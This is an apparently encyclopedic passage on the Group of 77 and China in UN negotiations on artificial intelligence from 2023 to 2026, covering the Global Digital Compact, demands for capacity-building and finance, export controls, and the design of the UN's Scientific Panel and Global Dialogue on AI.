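# The Group of 77 and China in UN negotiations on artificial intelligence

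## The bloc and the first UN agreements on AI, 2023–2024

The Group of 77 and China is the bloc through which developing countries negotiate jointly at the United Nations. It dates from the trade and aid disputes of the 1960s, and most of its work still concerns economic development. Since 2023 it has brought the same concerns to UN talks on artificial intelligence. The Group sees AI as first a development issue and holds that poorer countries need skills, technology and finance from richer ones, as well as an equal say in the rules.

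This builds on an older complaint about the digital divide, the gap between those who have good access to the internet and other digital technology and those who do not. The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to build, adapt, use and govern AI. It is probably harder to close, because developers need chips and data centres to train and run large AI systems, and a few companies and countries hold most of this computing capacity, known as compute. Fears about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, play little part in the agreements of 2023 and 2024. These fears include mass-casualty misuse and loss of human control.

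### Who belongs and who speaks

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group of 77 on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. The Group now has 134 members, more than two thirds of the UN's membership, but keeps the original name for its historical significance. One member chairs it for a year at a time, in rotation between Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Cuba held the chair in New York in 2023, Uganda held it in 2024, and Uruguay holds it in 2026. The chair coordinates the members and speaks for them. Fairly junior diplomats can do this work, and third secretaries at the Cuban and Ugandan missions delivered several of the Group's main statements on AI.

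Members settle a joint position by consensus, which takes time. When the first full draft of the Global Digital Compact appeared in April 2024, the Group asked for a delay before the first reading so that delegations could consult their capitals and the Group could coordinate. A position that all 134 governments can accept also tends to leave out whatever divides them, and members then add their own points after endorsing the chair's statement. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), a machine-generated and so not wholly reliable summary of a session on 29 February 2024, reports that Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Colombia and Côte d'Ivoire all aligned themselves with Uganda. Bangladesh then asked for digital sovereignty as a leading principle, while Colombia defended the multistakeholder model of internet governance, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside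 states. Those two aims are in tension, and in the joint statement Uganda asked only that the Compact cover internet governance, without specifying how.

China is named separately because, according to Wikipedia's *Group of 77*, it does not consider itself a member. It still supports the Group, contributes money to it and joins its official statements. China therefore also accepted what the Group said on AI, though it often goes further under its own name.

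### How the General Assembly agrees on a text

An ordinary General Assembly resolution starts with a sponsor, a state that writes a draft, takes it through informal consultations and gathers co-sponsors. For a large text such as the Compact, the Assembly's president appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, who control the drafting. They issue a "zero draft", delegations comment and propose amendments in successive readings, and numbered revisions follow until no delegation objects. Sweden co-facilitated the Compact talks throughout, first with Rwanda and then with Zambia.

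Consensus here means that the Assembly adopts a text without a vote. A delegation can dislike much of the text, put its reservations on the record and still let it pass. This method gives delegations that hold out considerable leverage and encourages vague wording. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, observed that successive revisions of the Compact made the text vaguer to secure broad agreement.

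None of the AI texts of 2024 binds any state, because the Assembly can recommend policies to governments but cannot impose them. It can, however, set up UN bodies and request reports from the Secretary-General. Delegations spent months on single adjectives because a phrase the Assembly has adopted becomes "agreed language", which diplomats cite in the next negotiation.

### Cuba's statement and the Havana declaration

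The Secretary-General proposed a Global Digital Compact in 2021, which leaders were to agree at a Summit of the Future in September 2024. Preparations began in February 2023, and UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024) counts 15 meetings and thematic "deep dives" up to April 2024. One of these, on 25 May 2023, dealt with AI and other emerging technologies, and Adiel Guevara Rodríguez, a third secretary at Cuba's mission, set out the Group's first position on AI there.

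The Group of 77 (2023) began with the digital divide. It cited a UN estimate that AI might add between 13 and 16 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030, and warned that developing countries lacked the connections and infrastructure to share in the gain. It suggested that the Compact explore norms and regulatory standards for the use of AI in sustainable development, with developing countries participating effectively in writing them. It also asked for capacity-building, meaning help to build the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to make, use and govern AI.

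Near the end of the statement, Cuba made its boldest request, though in cautious terms. It asked that the Compact "consider and evaluate the need" for an international technology framework giving developing countries "preferential access" to relevant advanced technologies and "ending discriminatory restrictions". Preferential access would mean better terms than the market gives, much as poor countries sometimes pay lower tariffs. Cuba did not say which country's restrictions it meant. But the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and had kept an embargo on Cuba for decades, so both Cuba, the Group's chair, and China, its most powerful partner, had a direct interest in the request. The only danger Cuba spelled out was a wider divide.

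In September 2023 the Group's heads of state and government met in Havana for a summit on science, technology and innovation. The *Havana Declaration on "Current Development Challenges"* (2023) has 47 paragraphs and mentions AI once, at the end of a paragraph on affordable internet connections, where the leaders asked for its "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use". The declaration is relevant to AI mainly because of its general demands. The leaders repeated the call for preferential access and an end to discriminatory restrictions, this time naming the Compact as part of the framework for achieving both. They rejected technological monopolies and opposed any restriction on developing countries' access to digital equipment. They also agreed to work towards a common position on the Compact, which Uganda was responsible for negotiating.

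### The Compact under Uganda's chairmanship

Uganda first raised AI on the group's behalf on 7 February 2024, during talks on the Pact for the Future, the larger agreement to which the Compact would be annexed. The Group of 77 (2024) wanted all countries to participate fully and equally in any decisions on the international governance of AI. It also asked for technology "on favorable terms" and for rules that addressed misuse, including by criminals.

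Three weeks later the co-facilitators showed delegations an outline of the Compact with only a placeholder for the AI chapter, pending other discussions. The United States was then negotiating its own resolution on AI in the Assembly. In its comments of 29 February, the Group of 77 argued that those talks should not pre-empt the Compact. It said the missing chapter should include equal participation by all countries, a "vital leading role" for the UN, and capacity-building with technology transfer, which means passing equipment, know-how or the rights to use them to those who lack them.

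The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, released on 1 April 2024, was 13 pages long and included a full chapter on AI. The working text then grew to more than 70 pages. The Group of 77 was relieved when the co-facilitators presented a first revision on 16 May that was back to 13 pages.

| The Group's demand | Zero draft, April 2024 | First revision, May 2024 | Adopted Compact, September 2024 | Result |
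|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer without added conditions | "Voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" in one paragraph, no condition in two others | "Voluntary" gone, "on mutually agreed terms" in all three | "On mutually agreed terms" | Weakened |
| A "vital leading role" for the UN in AI governance | A "central role" in supporting it | A "vital role" in supporting and facilitating it | An "important role" | Weakened |
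| Equal participation by all countries | A general principle, absent from the AI chapter | "Full and equal participation of all countries" | "Full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries" | Kept |

The longest dispute was over technology transfer. The qualifiers "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" both protect the owner of a technology, usually a company, which may set a price for it or decline to share it. In December 2023, the Group of 77 recalled that it had called such qualifiers unacceptable in a letter that August, arguing that they went beyond the 2030 Agenda, the UN's 2015 development plan. It repeated the objection in its reply to the zero draft.

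The argument was only half right, because the words "as mutually agreed" do appear in the 2030 Agenda's target on environmentally sound technology, but they follow a promise of favourable, concessional and preferential terms. The Compact kept the condition and left out the promise. The May revision was, on balance, worse for the Group than the zero draft. The co-facilitators deleted "voluntary", but they also added "on mutually agreed terms" in the two places where the zero draft had mentioned technology transfer without any condition.

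Preferential access, the boldest of Cuba's requests in 2023, never appeared in the drafts. Uganda did not press for it in its February and April comments on the Compact, so the Group seems to have dropped it before the bargaining began. The Group pursued the accompanying demand, for an end to discriminatory restrictions, in another form. It twice asked the co-facilitators to name "UCMs" (unilateral coercive measures, the UN's term for sanctions that states impose on their own authority) as an obstacle to digital technology. The UN text of May does not mention them, but it includes a commitment to an "open, fair, inclusive and non-discriminatory digital environment". This wording is close to a phrase the Group had used, but omits the reference to sanctions.

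The adjective describing the UN's role weakened from "central" to "vital" to "important", and "leading" was never included. The verbs probably matter more, because a UN that supports governance is helping others to govern. The Group had also limited its own demand in April, when it insisted that delegations consider new bodies only where these would fill a gap or reinforce existing arrangements, since the UN was short of money.

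Equal participation was the easiest demand to grant because it required nobody to give anything up at the time, but it did change the proposed institutions. The zero draft had proposed a yearly dialogue among experts from industry, civil society, academia, and government AI safety institutes or similar offices, which few developing countries had. In May this became a contact group of government officials responsible for AI safety and governance. The adopted Compact promised a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance open to all governments and other stakeholders, and left the design of both to later talks. It also replaced the drafts' plan for a $100 million AI fund with a request for voluntary financing options.

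Agreement was in doubt until late, and Tech Policy Press reported that close observers feared the complicated negotiations would fail. The Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote on 22 September 2024, after voting to set aside a last-minute Russian amendment. Speaking for the Group of 77, Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, regretted that, on climate change, the Pact fell short on developed countries' duty to provide finance, technology and capacity-building. On AI, Nabbanja simply listed the new dialogue among the things states had agreed.

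### Two resolutions, one from Washington and one from Beijing

While these talks went on, the Assembly adopted its first two resolutions devoted to AI, both without a vote. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March 2024, and China led the second, resolution 78/311, adopted on 1 July.

Members of the Group were among the first sponsors of both the American and the Chinese drafts. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the American draft, started with 55 sponsors, including Japan, Israel, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union, as well as some twenty members of the Group, among them Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the Chinese draft, started with 28,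 nearly all from the Group, including Cuba, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda, which chaired the Group at the time. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on both lists.

The overlap between backers of the American and Chinese resolutions grew. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that more than 120 states besides the United States backed the American text, and China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports over 140 co-sponsors for the Chinese one. Since the Assembly has 193 members, at least 67 states must have backed both.

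Their first operative paragraphs begin with the same promise, to bridge AI and other digital divides "between and within countries", but the texts then differ. In the American text, the Assembly next turned to promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and it encouraged 17 measures, including testing before release, reporting incidents and labelling AI-generated content. Aid to developing countries has its own substantial paragraph, but it is one part of that larger scheme.

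The Chinese text is mainly about capacity-building. The Assembly encouraged richer states to fund training, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres, called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", and asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties developing countries face. The text also mentions human rights and safety, mostly in phrases taken from the American resolution, which it reaffirms by name. It calls for the UN to play a "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation, but not in setting rules for AI.

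Fortune (2024) reported that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and the Chinese one as about capacity-building. Fu also thanked the United States for its positive role. He was being partly diplomatic, but the texts support his description. Both resolutions covered training and equipment for governments that wanted them. Governments worried about unsafe systems could support China's draft without giving up the American definition of trustworthy AI, which the draft repeated. Both texts left out military uses, and neither set separate rules for frontier models, so the hardest disputes between the two sponsors did not arise.

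Neither resolution obliged anyone to provide money or other resources. Both mention technology transfer, but only "on mutually agreed terms". Uganda, speaking for the Group, had called that wording excessive in April, but by the end of June it was among the first sponsors of a Chinese draft that contained it.

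## What the bloc asks for: skills, technology, computing power and money

Delegations in New York spent the first half of 2026 preparing for the first Global Dialogue, the meeting on AI governance that the Compact had promised, which was due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The preparations gave the Group a new occasion to set out its demands, and Uruguay, then its chair, was more specific than Cuba or Uganda had been.

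### Five different demands

The Group of 77 made most of its requests in a single statement on 8 May. The requests are easy to confuse because the Group tends to list them together, but each would give a country something different. Suppose a health ministry wants software that finds tuberculosis on chest X-rays.

| Demand | What it provides | What the ministry would get |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Skills, from everyday use to engineering | Staff who can operate and maintain the software |
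| Institution-building | Lasting organisations, such as universities, research centres and regulators | A regulator able to test the software before hospitals rely on it |
| Access to compute, data and models | The use of these things, whoever owns them | Rented computing time, a collection of X-rays and an existing model to adapt |
| Technology transfer | Equipment, know-how or rights that the recipient keeps | The supplier's methods and a licence to alter the software |
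| Finance | Money for any of the above | A grant or a cheap loan |

Capacity-building in the narrow sense means training people and building institutions. In Geneva the Group of 77 asked that capacity-building become a "permanent pillar" of international cooperation and go beyond "isolated training activities". Institutions matter because newly trained engineers often emigrate if they have no laboratory or agency to work in.

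Technology transfer gives the recipient control that access leaves with the provider. A ministry that rents computing time loses it when the contract ends or the provider leaves the country, but it keeps equipment and know-how that a supplier has handed over. Openly published models fall in between, because anyone may download and adapt them but the developer usually keeps the training data and much of the expertise. The G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025), which foreign ministers adopted in New York that September, counts open AI models among the "digital public goods" that countries can adapt to their own development needs.

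The Group's members need good data sets in their own languages and want a share of what others earn from data collected in their countries. The ministers called for a global framework that would distribute the "monetary and non-monetary benefits" of data to developing countries. *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), from the South Centre, a Geneva think tank that developing countries set up, goes further than the ministers and proposes treating AI training data as a "sovereign resource". The ministers upheld digital sovereignty but also recognised the importance of letting data flow freely within the law. They did not say how a government should choose when the two conflict.

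The requested terms for technology transfer changed from one statement to the next. On 8 May Uruguay asked for "fair and equitable" terms. Five days later the Group of 77 asked for transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", close to Cuba's abandoned request of 2023. In July it mentioned technology transfer without specifying terms. The Group probably regards preferential terms as an opening bid.

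Its request for money also became milder. In 2025 the ministers wanted developed countries in particular to increase investment and "long-term financial support" for AI capacity-building. By July 2026 the Group was asking governments to put into operation "innovative voluntary financing options", a phrase from the Compact that does not oblige any donor to contribute.

### The argument for public money

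The complaint behind these demands is as old as the Group. In September 2026 its foreign ministers repeated, in the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), that the imbalances in trade, finance and technology that led to the Group's founding persist. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A few countries and companies hold most of the means of making AI.
2. Access to finished AI products leaves other countries as consumers.
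3. Markets will not close the gap.

Conclusion: governments should pay to build capacity in developing countries.

There is strong evidence that AI resources are concentrated. The Scientific Panel, the UN's body of 40 experts on AI, published a preliminary report shortly before the Geneva meeting. Uruguay welcomed it there as scientific confirmation that a few hold most of the world's computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise. In a 2025 dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, the research group Epoch AI put the United States' share of total computing power at about 75% and China's at about 15%. These shares are rough, because the dataset covers perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity, and they are based on where the machines are, not who owns them. But they leave only about a tenth for all other countries combined, so computing power would still be concentrated even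 if the estimates were some way off.

The same figures only partly fit the Group's account of who is responsible. Uruguay said on 8 May that the countries and corporations in control were "mainly from the North". That is true of the United States, but China, which speaks alongside the Group, has the second-largest share of computing power. The Group's members share the remaining tenth with Europe, Japan and everyone else.

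Uruguay said that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers" of AI, and in Geneva it predicted that the next divide would be in the capacity to shape the technology. The co-chairs of the Geneva meeting, El Salvador and Estonia, adopted much of this view. In their summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in part, they wrote that AI's promise depends on building "capacity, not access alone".

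I think this is the weakest of the three premises as a general claim, because consumers can gain a great deal. Most countries import their aircraft and many of their medicines, and a clinic can use good software from abroad. The Group has a better case on language and culture. Developers train most systems on a small number of languages, and the results may serve speakers of other languages badly. A government without its own experts must also take the seller's word for what a system can do. Solving these problems requires people who can test and adapt models, but it does not require every country to train its own frontier model.

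**Markets.** The fullest support for this premise comes from UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2025 report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little expertise and usually no AI strategy. Tier 1 countries have some basic computing power and are trying out early applications. In both tiers, returns are often too low for the risk to attract enough private investment. Development banks and patient investors become interested in the middle tiers, and tier 4 countries, which train large models themselves, rely heavily on private money.

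Markets fail the Group's poorest countries, but not all of its members. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates attract private investment in data centres, while other members are among the world's least developed countries. The Group asks for finance for "developing countries" in general, whereas Guterres's analysis supports subsidies mainly for the poorest.

Even for those countries, the premises show that someone other than private investors must pay, but not that rich governments owe the money. To argue that they do, the Group cites promises that governments have already made on financing for development. Guterres instead appealed to donors' self-interest, arguing that neglected regions would become new markets once they had AI infrastructure.

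### From the Compact's request to a proposed fund

In July 2025, Guterres submitted the voluntary financing options that the Compact had requested. The UN's page on this commitment, *Objective 5.9*, lists the milestone as completed, since it required only a report.

The main option was a Global Fund for AI, which an expert advisory body had recommended in 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". Guterres suggested an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the money would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1, where they would have a national strategy and a minimum of skills, compute, data and models. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on the fund's steering committee, and the fund would close once it had met its goals.

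Larger sums had already been announced. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to establish a $60 billion fund, but Guterres warned that several such announcements had no identified source of money. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

Governments and philanthropies would supply the Global Fund's core money. Guterres also suggested several less usual sources:

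- Technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion this way, they would need to apply it to between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions. Guterres's precedent was a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. That is less than the Fund's upper target, over almost twenty years, and France and other governments made their charge compulsory.
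- Investors could buy AI development bonds, which donor governments would repay over many years. Similar bonds for vaccines work because donors make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. Bonds of this kind bring money forward, but a donor still has to promise it.
- Creditors could cancel a country's debts if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity. This gives quick relief to an indebted government, and the creditor bears the cost.

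After submitting these options, Guterres said in a speech published by the United Nations that consultations on establishing the fund would begin soon. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set a target of $3 billion, the top of the earlier range, but named no donor. According to a transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026), he called this sum less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true of the very largest companies.

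The plan for the Global Dialogue left out the Fund, and in April the Group of 77 asked for it to be included. But the Group's July statement in Geneva referred only to voluntary financing options and did not name the Fund, although the South Centre did. Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that at the same meeting Guterres called public support for AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" next to private spending on infrastructure.

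The Fund was still only a proposal on 17 July 2026, when Guterres promised in Shanghai to present recommendations for it soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). A separate plan for a UN-supported network of training and exchange centres was further along, and over 20 countries, including China, had nominated institutions. Such centres are useful, but they are contributions in kind, and the host country largely decides what to offer. Guterres's term ends at the end of 2026, so his successor will probably have to raise the $3 billion.

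### What $3 billion would buy

Divided equally among the Group's 134 members, $3 billion comes to about $22.4 million each. Over four years that is $5.6 million a year.

Colossus, a supercomputer that the American company xAI built in Memphis, gives a rough price for computing power. Epoch AI ranked it as the largest AI supercomputer in March 2025 and put its cost at about $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip including the surrounding hardware. At that price, the entire Fund would buy about 86,000 chips, less than half as many as Colossus has. Divided equally, that is about 640 chips for each member of the Group.

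If a member spent its share on training instead of chips, it could train about 1,100 people for a year, assuming advanced training costs $20,000 per person (costs vary widely). Splitting the money evenly would pay for 320 chips and 560 trained people, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or repairs.

Guterres does not intend an equal split. The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked or are small islands. If only those states shared the money, each would get about $32.6 million, enough to buy about 930 chips. With $1 billion, the bottom of the range, each would get about $11 million.

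A few hundred chips are enough to support a good university laboratory and to adapt existing models to local languages, but far too few to train a competitive frontier model. Guterres's "floor" therefore seems a realistic aim for a fund of this size, but closing the AI divide, as the Group wants, would cost much more.

### Sanctions and export controls

Some members could not freely spend the money even if they had it, because other governments restrict what they may buy. The Group usually calls such restrictions "unilateral coercive measures", as it did in the Compact talks. Some are sanctions against a country, such as the American embargo on Cuba, while others are export controls on particular goods and uses, such as advanced chips for Chinese data centres. In their 2025 declaration, the G77 ministers demanded the immediate end of all coercive economic measures against developing countries,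 including laws with "extraterritorial impact". This seems to cover American chip controls, which also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology. But the demand appears among the ministers' economic requests, not in their paragraphs on AI.

The Group raised the issue of coercive measures in the AI talks in 2026, but with decreasing force. In April it wanted the Dialogue to discuss how these measures affect developing countries' ability to develop AI and benefit from it. In May it said that measures restricting technology flows "must be carefully examined". It did not raise the issue in its July statement.

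Supporters of export controls on advanced chips point out that the same data centre can train a medical model, help design weapons or run mass surveillance. The United States gave China's military modernisation as its main concern when it restricted chip exports in 2022. Sellers can do little to supervise how chips are used once they are abroad, but very few companies can make them, so it is practical for a government to control their sale. The case for controls can extend to countries that pose no threat themselves, because buyers there might resell or rent the chips to customers the controls are meant to stop.

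This argument is much stronger for a military rival than for a small, poor country, where it rests almost entirely on the risk of resale. The Biden administration still announced limits in January 2025 that would have capped or barred large chip exports to every member of the Group. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. For countries not already under an arms embargo, the rule exempted orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips. An equal share of the Global Fund would buy well under half that number, so money and electricity probably limit most of the Group's poorer members more than export controls do. The controls matter more to China, to countries under sanctions and to wealthier members planning large data centres.

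### Objections from business and from Southern civil society

Companies can object that a country's own policies matter more than transfers from abroad. Investors want reliable electricity, clear rules on data and customers who can pay, and donated chips will go unused without them. Guterres's financing report lends this some support, since 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. Companies also have less reason to develop or bring in technology if they expect to share it on terms they would not have chosen.

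The Group accepts part of this business objection. In its May statement, it includes "enabling policy environments" in capacity-building and asks that programmes follow each country's own plans. It can also reply that good policy takes trained officials, whom poor governments struggle to pay, and that better laws will not make a very small market profitable. The objection is therefore a good reason to be wary of compulsory transfers and of hardware sent before anyone can run it, but not to refuse to train regulators, since that is how a country gets better policy.

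Civil society groups in developing countries have nearly the opposite worry. In July 2026 two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, addressed a joint statement to the Geneva meeting. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* quotes their charge that AI innovation has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". They said a handful of American and Chinese corporations dominate AI systems and control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. Lean (2026) reported in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* that the coalitions want "a South-led AI paradigm" instead.

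If they are right, aid could make the problem worse. A donor that gives a university free credits for one company's cloud service also gives that company a future customer, because staff learn its tools and switching later is expensive. This could happen under Guterres's own proposals. He suggested that companies offer cheap or at-cost services in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools".

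He also proposed safeguards. Recipients would have to request the help, independent experts would assess the Fund's investments, and an advisory group would guard against too much commercial influence. Open models and a small amount of local compute would also make it easier for a country to change suppliers. These measures would reduce dependence, but a country with 640 imported chips would still have to get replacements from abroad.

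The Group's preferred remedy is cooperation among developing countries, including joint research and applications built for local needs. This addresses the complaint about American companies better than the one about Chinese companies, because China is by far the largest AI power among the countries that speak through the Group, and cooperation within the bloc could easily mean buying Chinese systems. The two coalitions named both countries' companies, whereas Uruguay, speaking for the Group and China, blamed mainly the Global North.

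## Who should write the rules: the case for the United Nations

The Group also wants a say in the rules on AI, and it wants governments to agree on them at the UN. In April 2026 the Group of 77 asked for time at the Geneva meeting to discuss the UN's "central role" in AI governance, reviving an adjective that had dropped out of the Compact two years earlier. Its case for the UN rests on three claims:

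1. Every country can belong to the UN, so no government has to live with rules it had no chance to discuss.
2. Governments make the decisions there, not companies or experts.
3. UN agreements respect sovereignty and so preserve policy space, a government's freedom to choose its own development policies without outside rules binding it.

Negotiating parties can accept some of these claims and reject others. The European Union, for example, welcomed a UN panel on AI but wanted independent scientists to run it. Sovereignty can also conflict with the wish for common rules. An agreement strict enough to restrain an American or Chinese AI company would probably also limit what the Group's member governments could do with AI at home. In August 2025 the Group of 77 asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" that uphold "national sovereignty", without specifying which should take priority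 when they conflict.

### The G7 and the AI summits

The UN's universal membership is the Group's best argument, because most developing countries have little influence elsewhere. When France hosted the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, in June 2026, it brought in four of the Group's 134 members (Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya) as guests, along with South Korea. It also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to lunch with the leaders, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The G7's own leaders adopted the declarations.

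The AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 include more countries, but the host has the most influence over the agenda and the guest list. In February 2026, India became the first member of the Group to host one.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue for UN leadership but accept that the G7 and similar bodies can move faster on technical standards. They also report that 118 countries are outside existing international initiatives on AI governance. China is not a G7 member, so even a fast and well-designed G7 rule would not cover one of the two leading AI powers.

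### The 2025 negotiation

From January to August 2025, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led talks on the design of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the two bodies promised in the Compact. Iraq chaired the Group that year and delivered its statements, and Tony Oweke of Kenya's UN mission was the Group's lead negotiator, according to *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (Mwaniki, 2025).

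On 17 January the Group of 77 set out general principles. It wanted the Panel to help governments use AI for development, and the Dialogue to have "a strong intergovernmental foundation" so that states' priorities would be central to its outcomes. In February it proposed modelling the Panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments elect the scientists who lead the IPCC and approve its main summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later. But a full IPCC assessment takes five years or more, and an AI report that took as long would be out of date by the time it was published.

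On 14 March, the Group of 77 added that member states should elect the Panel's bureau and that the Panel should offer fellowships or training. It wanted the Dialogue to have one track for governments and another for everyone else, and to produce policy recommendations or "shared governance frameworks".

The draft of 15 May came closest to this design. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a "Plenary on AI" of states that would have met twice a year and elected half of the 20-member committee that appointed the experts. In June the co-facilitators dropped both the plenary and the committee. Their new draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), left the Secretary-General to propose a list of experts for the Assembly to appoint. Its list of topics for the Dialogue mentioned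 capacity-building only as "capacity gaps".

By mid-June the Group had declared that it could not support the text, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by the digital rights organisation GPD. In the next United Nations draft, the co-facilitators expanded a two-word phrase into a passage on access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing, and added a paragraph on help from UN agencies. The timing suggests that the Group's refusal prompted these changes.

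On 17 July the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put what they called the final draft under a silence procedure, so it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The draft no longer mentioned nominations by governments. A delegation presumably objected, because the text that the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August mentioned them again.

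### What the Group won and conceded

On the day of adoption, Iraq told the Assembly that the Group's "considerable flexibility" did not mean it would compromise on its core priorities of capacity-building, a part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, shows that the Group had compromised on all four.

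| Issue | The Group's position by March 2025 | Resolution 79/325 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Fellowships or training through the Panel | A topic for the Dialogue, and encouragement for UN agencies to help | Partly won |
| Nominations | A plenary of governments, and a bureau that states elect | The Secretary-General proposes 40 experts, giving "due consideration" to states' nominees, and the Assembly appoints them | Mostly conceded |
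| Outcomes | Policy recommendations, shared frameworks or similar | A co-chairs' summary each year, and "common understandings" after the second Dialogue | Weakened |
| Continuity | No high-level review and no yearly change of venue | A review in 2027, and alternation between Geneva and New York | Conceded |

The gain on capacity-building is modest because UN agencies must provide any help from their existing resources. The Group did better on nominations than the table suggests. The Assembly required balanced geographic representation and reserved one of the Panel's two co-chair posts for a developing country. It also allowed no more than two experts of the same nationality, which prevents American or Chinese experts from dominating the Panel.

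The July draft provided for a stronger outcome, a declaration negotiated by governments. Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will instead hold consultations to agree on common understandings, which need not take the form of a declaration. The Group had also wanted the Panel to commission studies to fill gaps in knowledge about developing countries, but the Assembly limited the Panel to existing research, which probably covers those countries least.

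The concession on continuity could be the most damaging. The experts have three-year terms, but the Assembly has scheduled only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. After that, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue.

The Group did not mention sovereignty in its January, February or March statements, but in August it put national sovereignty first among the principles that AI governance should uphold. At the time, it was accepting a Panel that governments would not run, so it may have wanted to formally state a limit.

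The Group probably gained more than it lost by giving up control of the Panel. The experts published a preliminary report less than five months after their appointment, which a plenary of governments would have been unlikely to do. Uruguay was then able to cite the report in Geneva.

### The vote on the Panel's members

The Secretary-General's list came from an open call. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and their co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

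On 12 February 2026, the United States asked the General Assembly to vote on appointments to the artificial intelligence panel. Such appointments often pass without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, 2 against and 2 abstentions. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, supported the list of nominees and regretted that a vote was held. Two members of the Group did not follow this position. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the list, and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine, which is not a member, also abstained, because of a Russian nominee whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

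Another 72 states cast no vote. Only about 60 UN members are outside the Group, so at least a dozen of the 72 must belong to it. The number is probably much higher, because most of those 60 are EU members or countries that joined the EU's statement welcoming the Panel, and they are likely to have voted. The Group therefore cannot count on 134 votes, even for a list it supports. Missing a vote does not imply opposition, however, since small missions cannot attend everything.

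### What small delegations need

Several of Uruguay's requests on 8 April 2026 were about being able to take part in the Dialogue. It asked what had become of the travel support mentioned in the resolution and whether there would be interpretation. It urged the co-chairs to keep avoiding simultaneous sessions, because many of the Group's delegations are small. It also wanted more speaking time for ministers and an explanation of how delegations would sign up to speak.

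A government that can afford to send only one official to Geneva will miss one of the discussions if those on safety and capacity-building overlap. Without interpretation, an official who works in French or Arabic has to follow a technical argument in English. The Group had opposed changing the venue each year for similar reasons.

The request for travel money is the hardest of these to meet. The Assembly only encouraged voluntary contributions, from companies and foundations as well as states. An AI company could therefore pay for officials to travel to talks on how to govern it, although the Assembly asked for contributions to be public.

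Written consultation is cheaper, and developing countries were well represented in it. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) found that more than half of the written suggestions submitted before the Geneva meeting came from Asia and Africa.

### The American refusal

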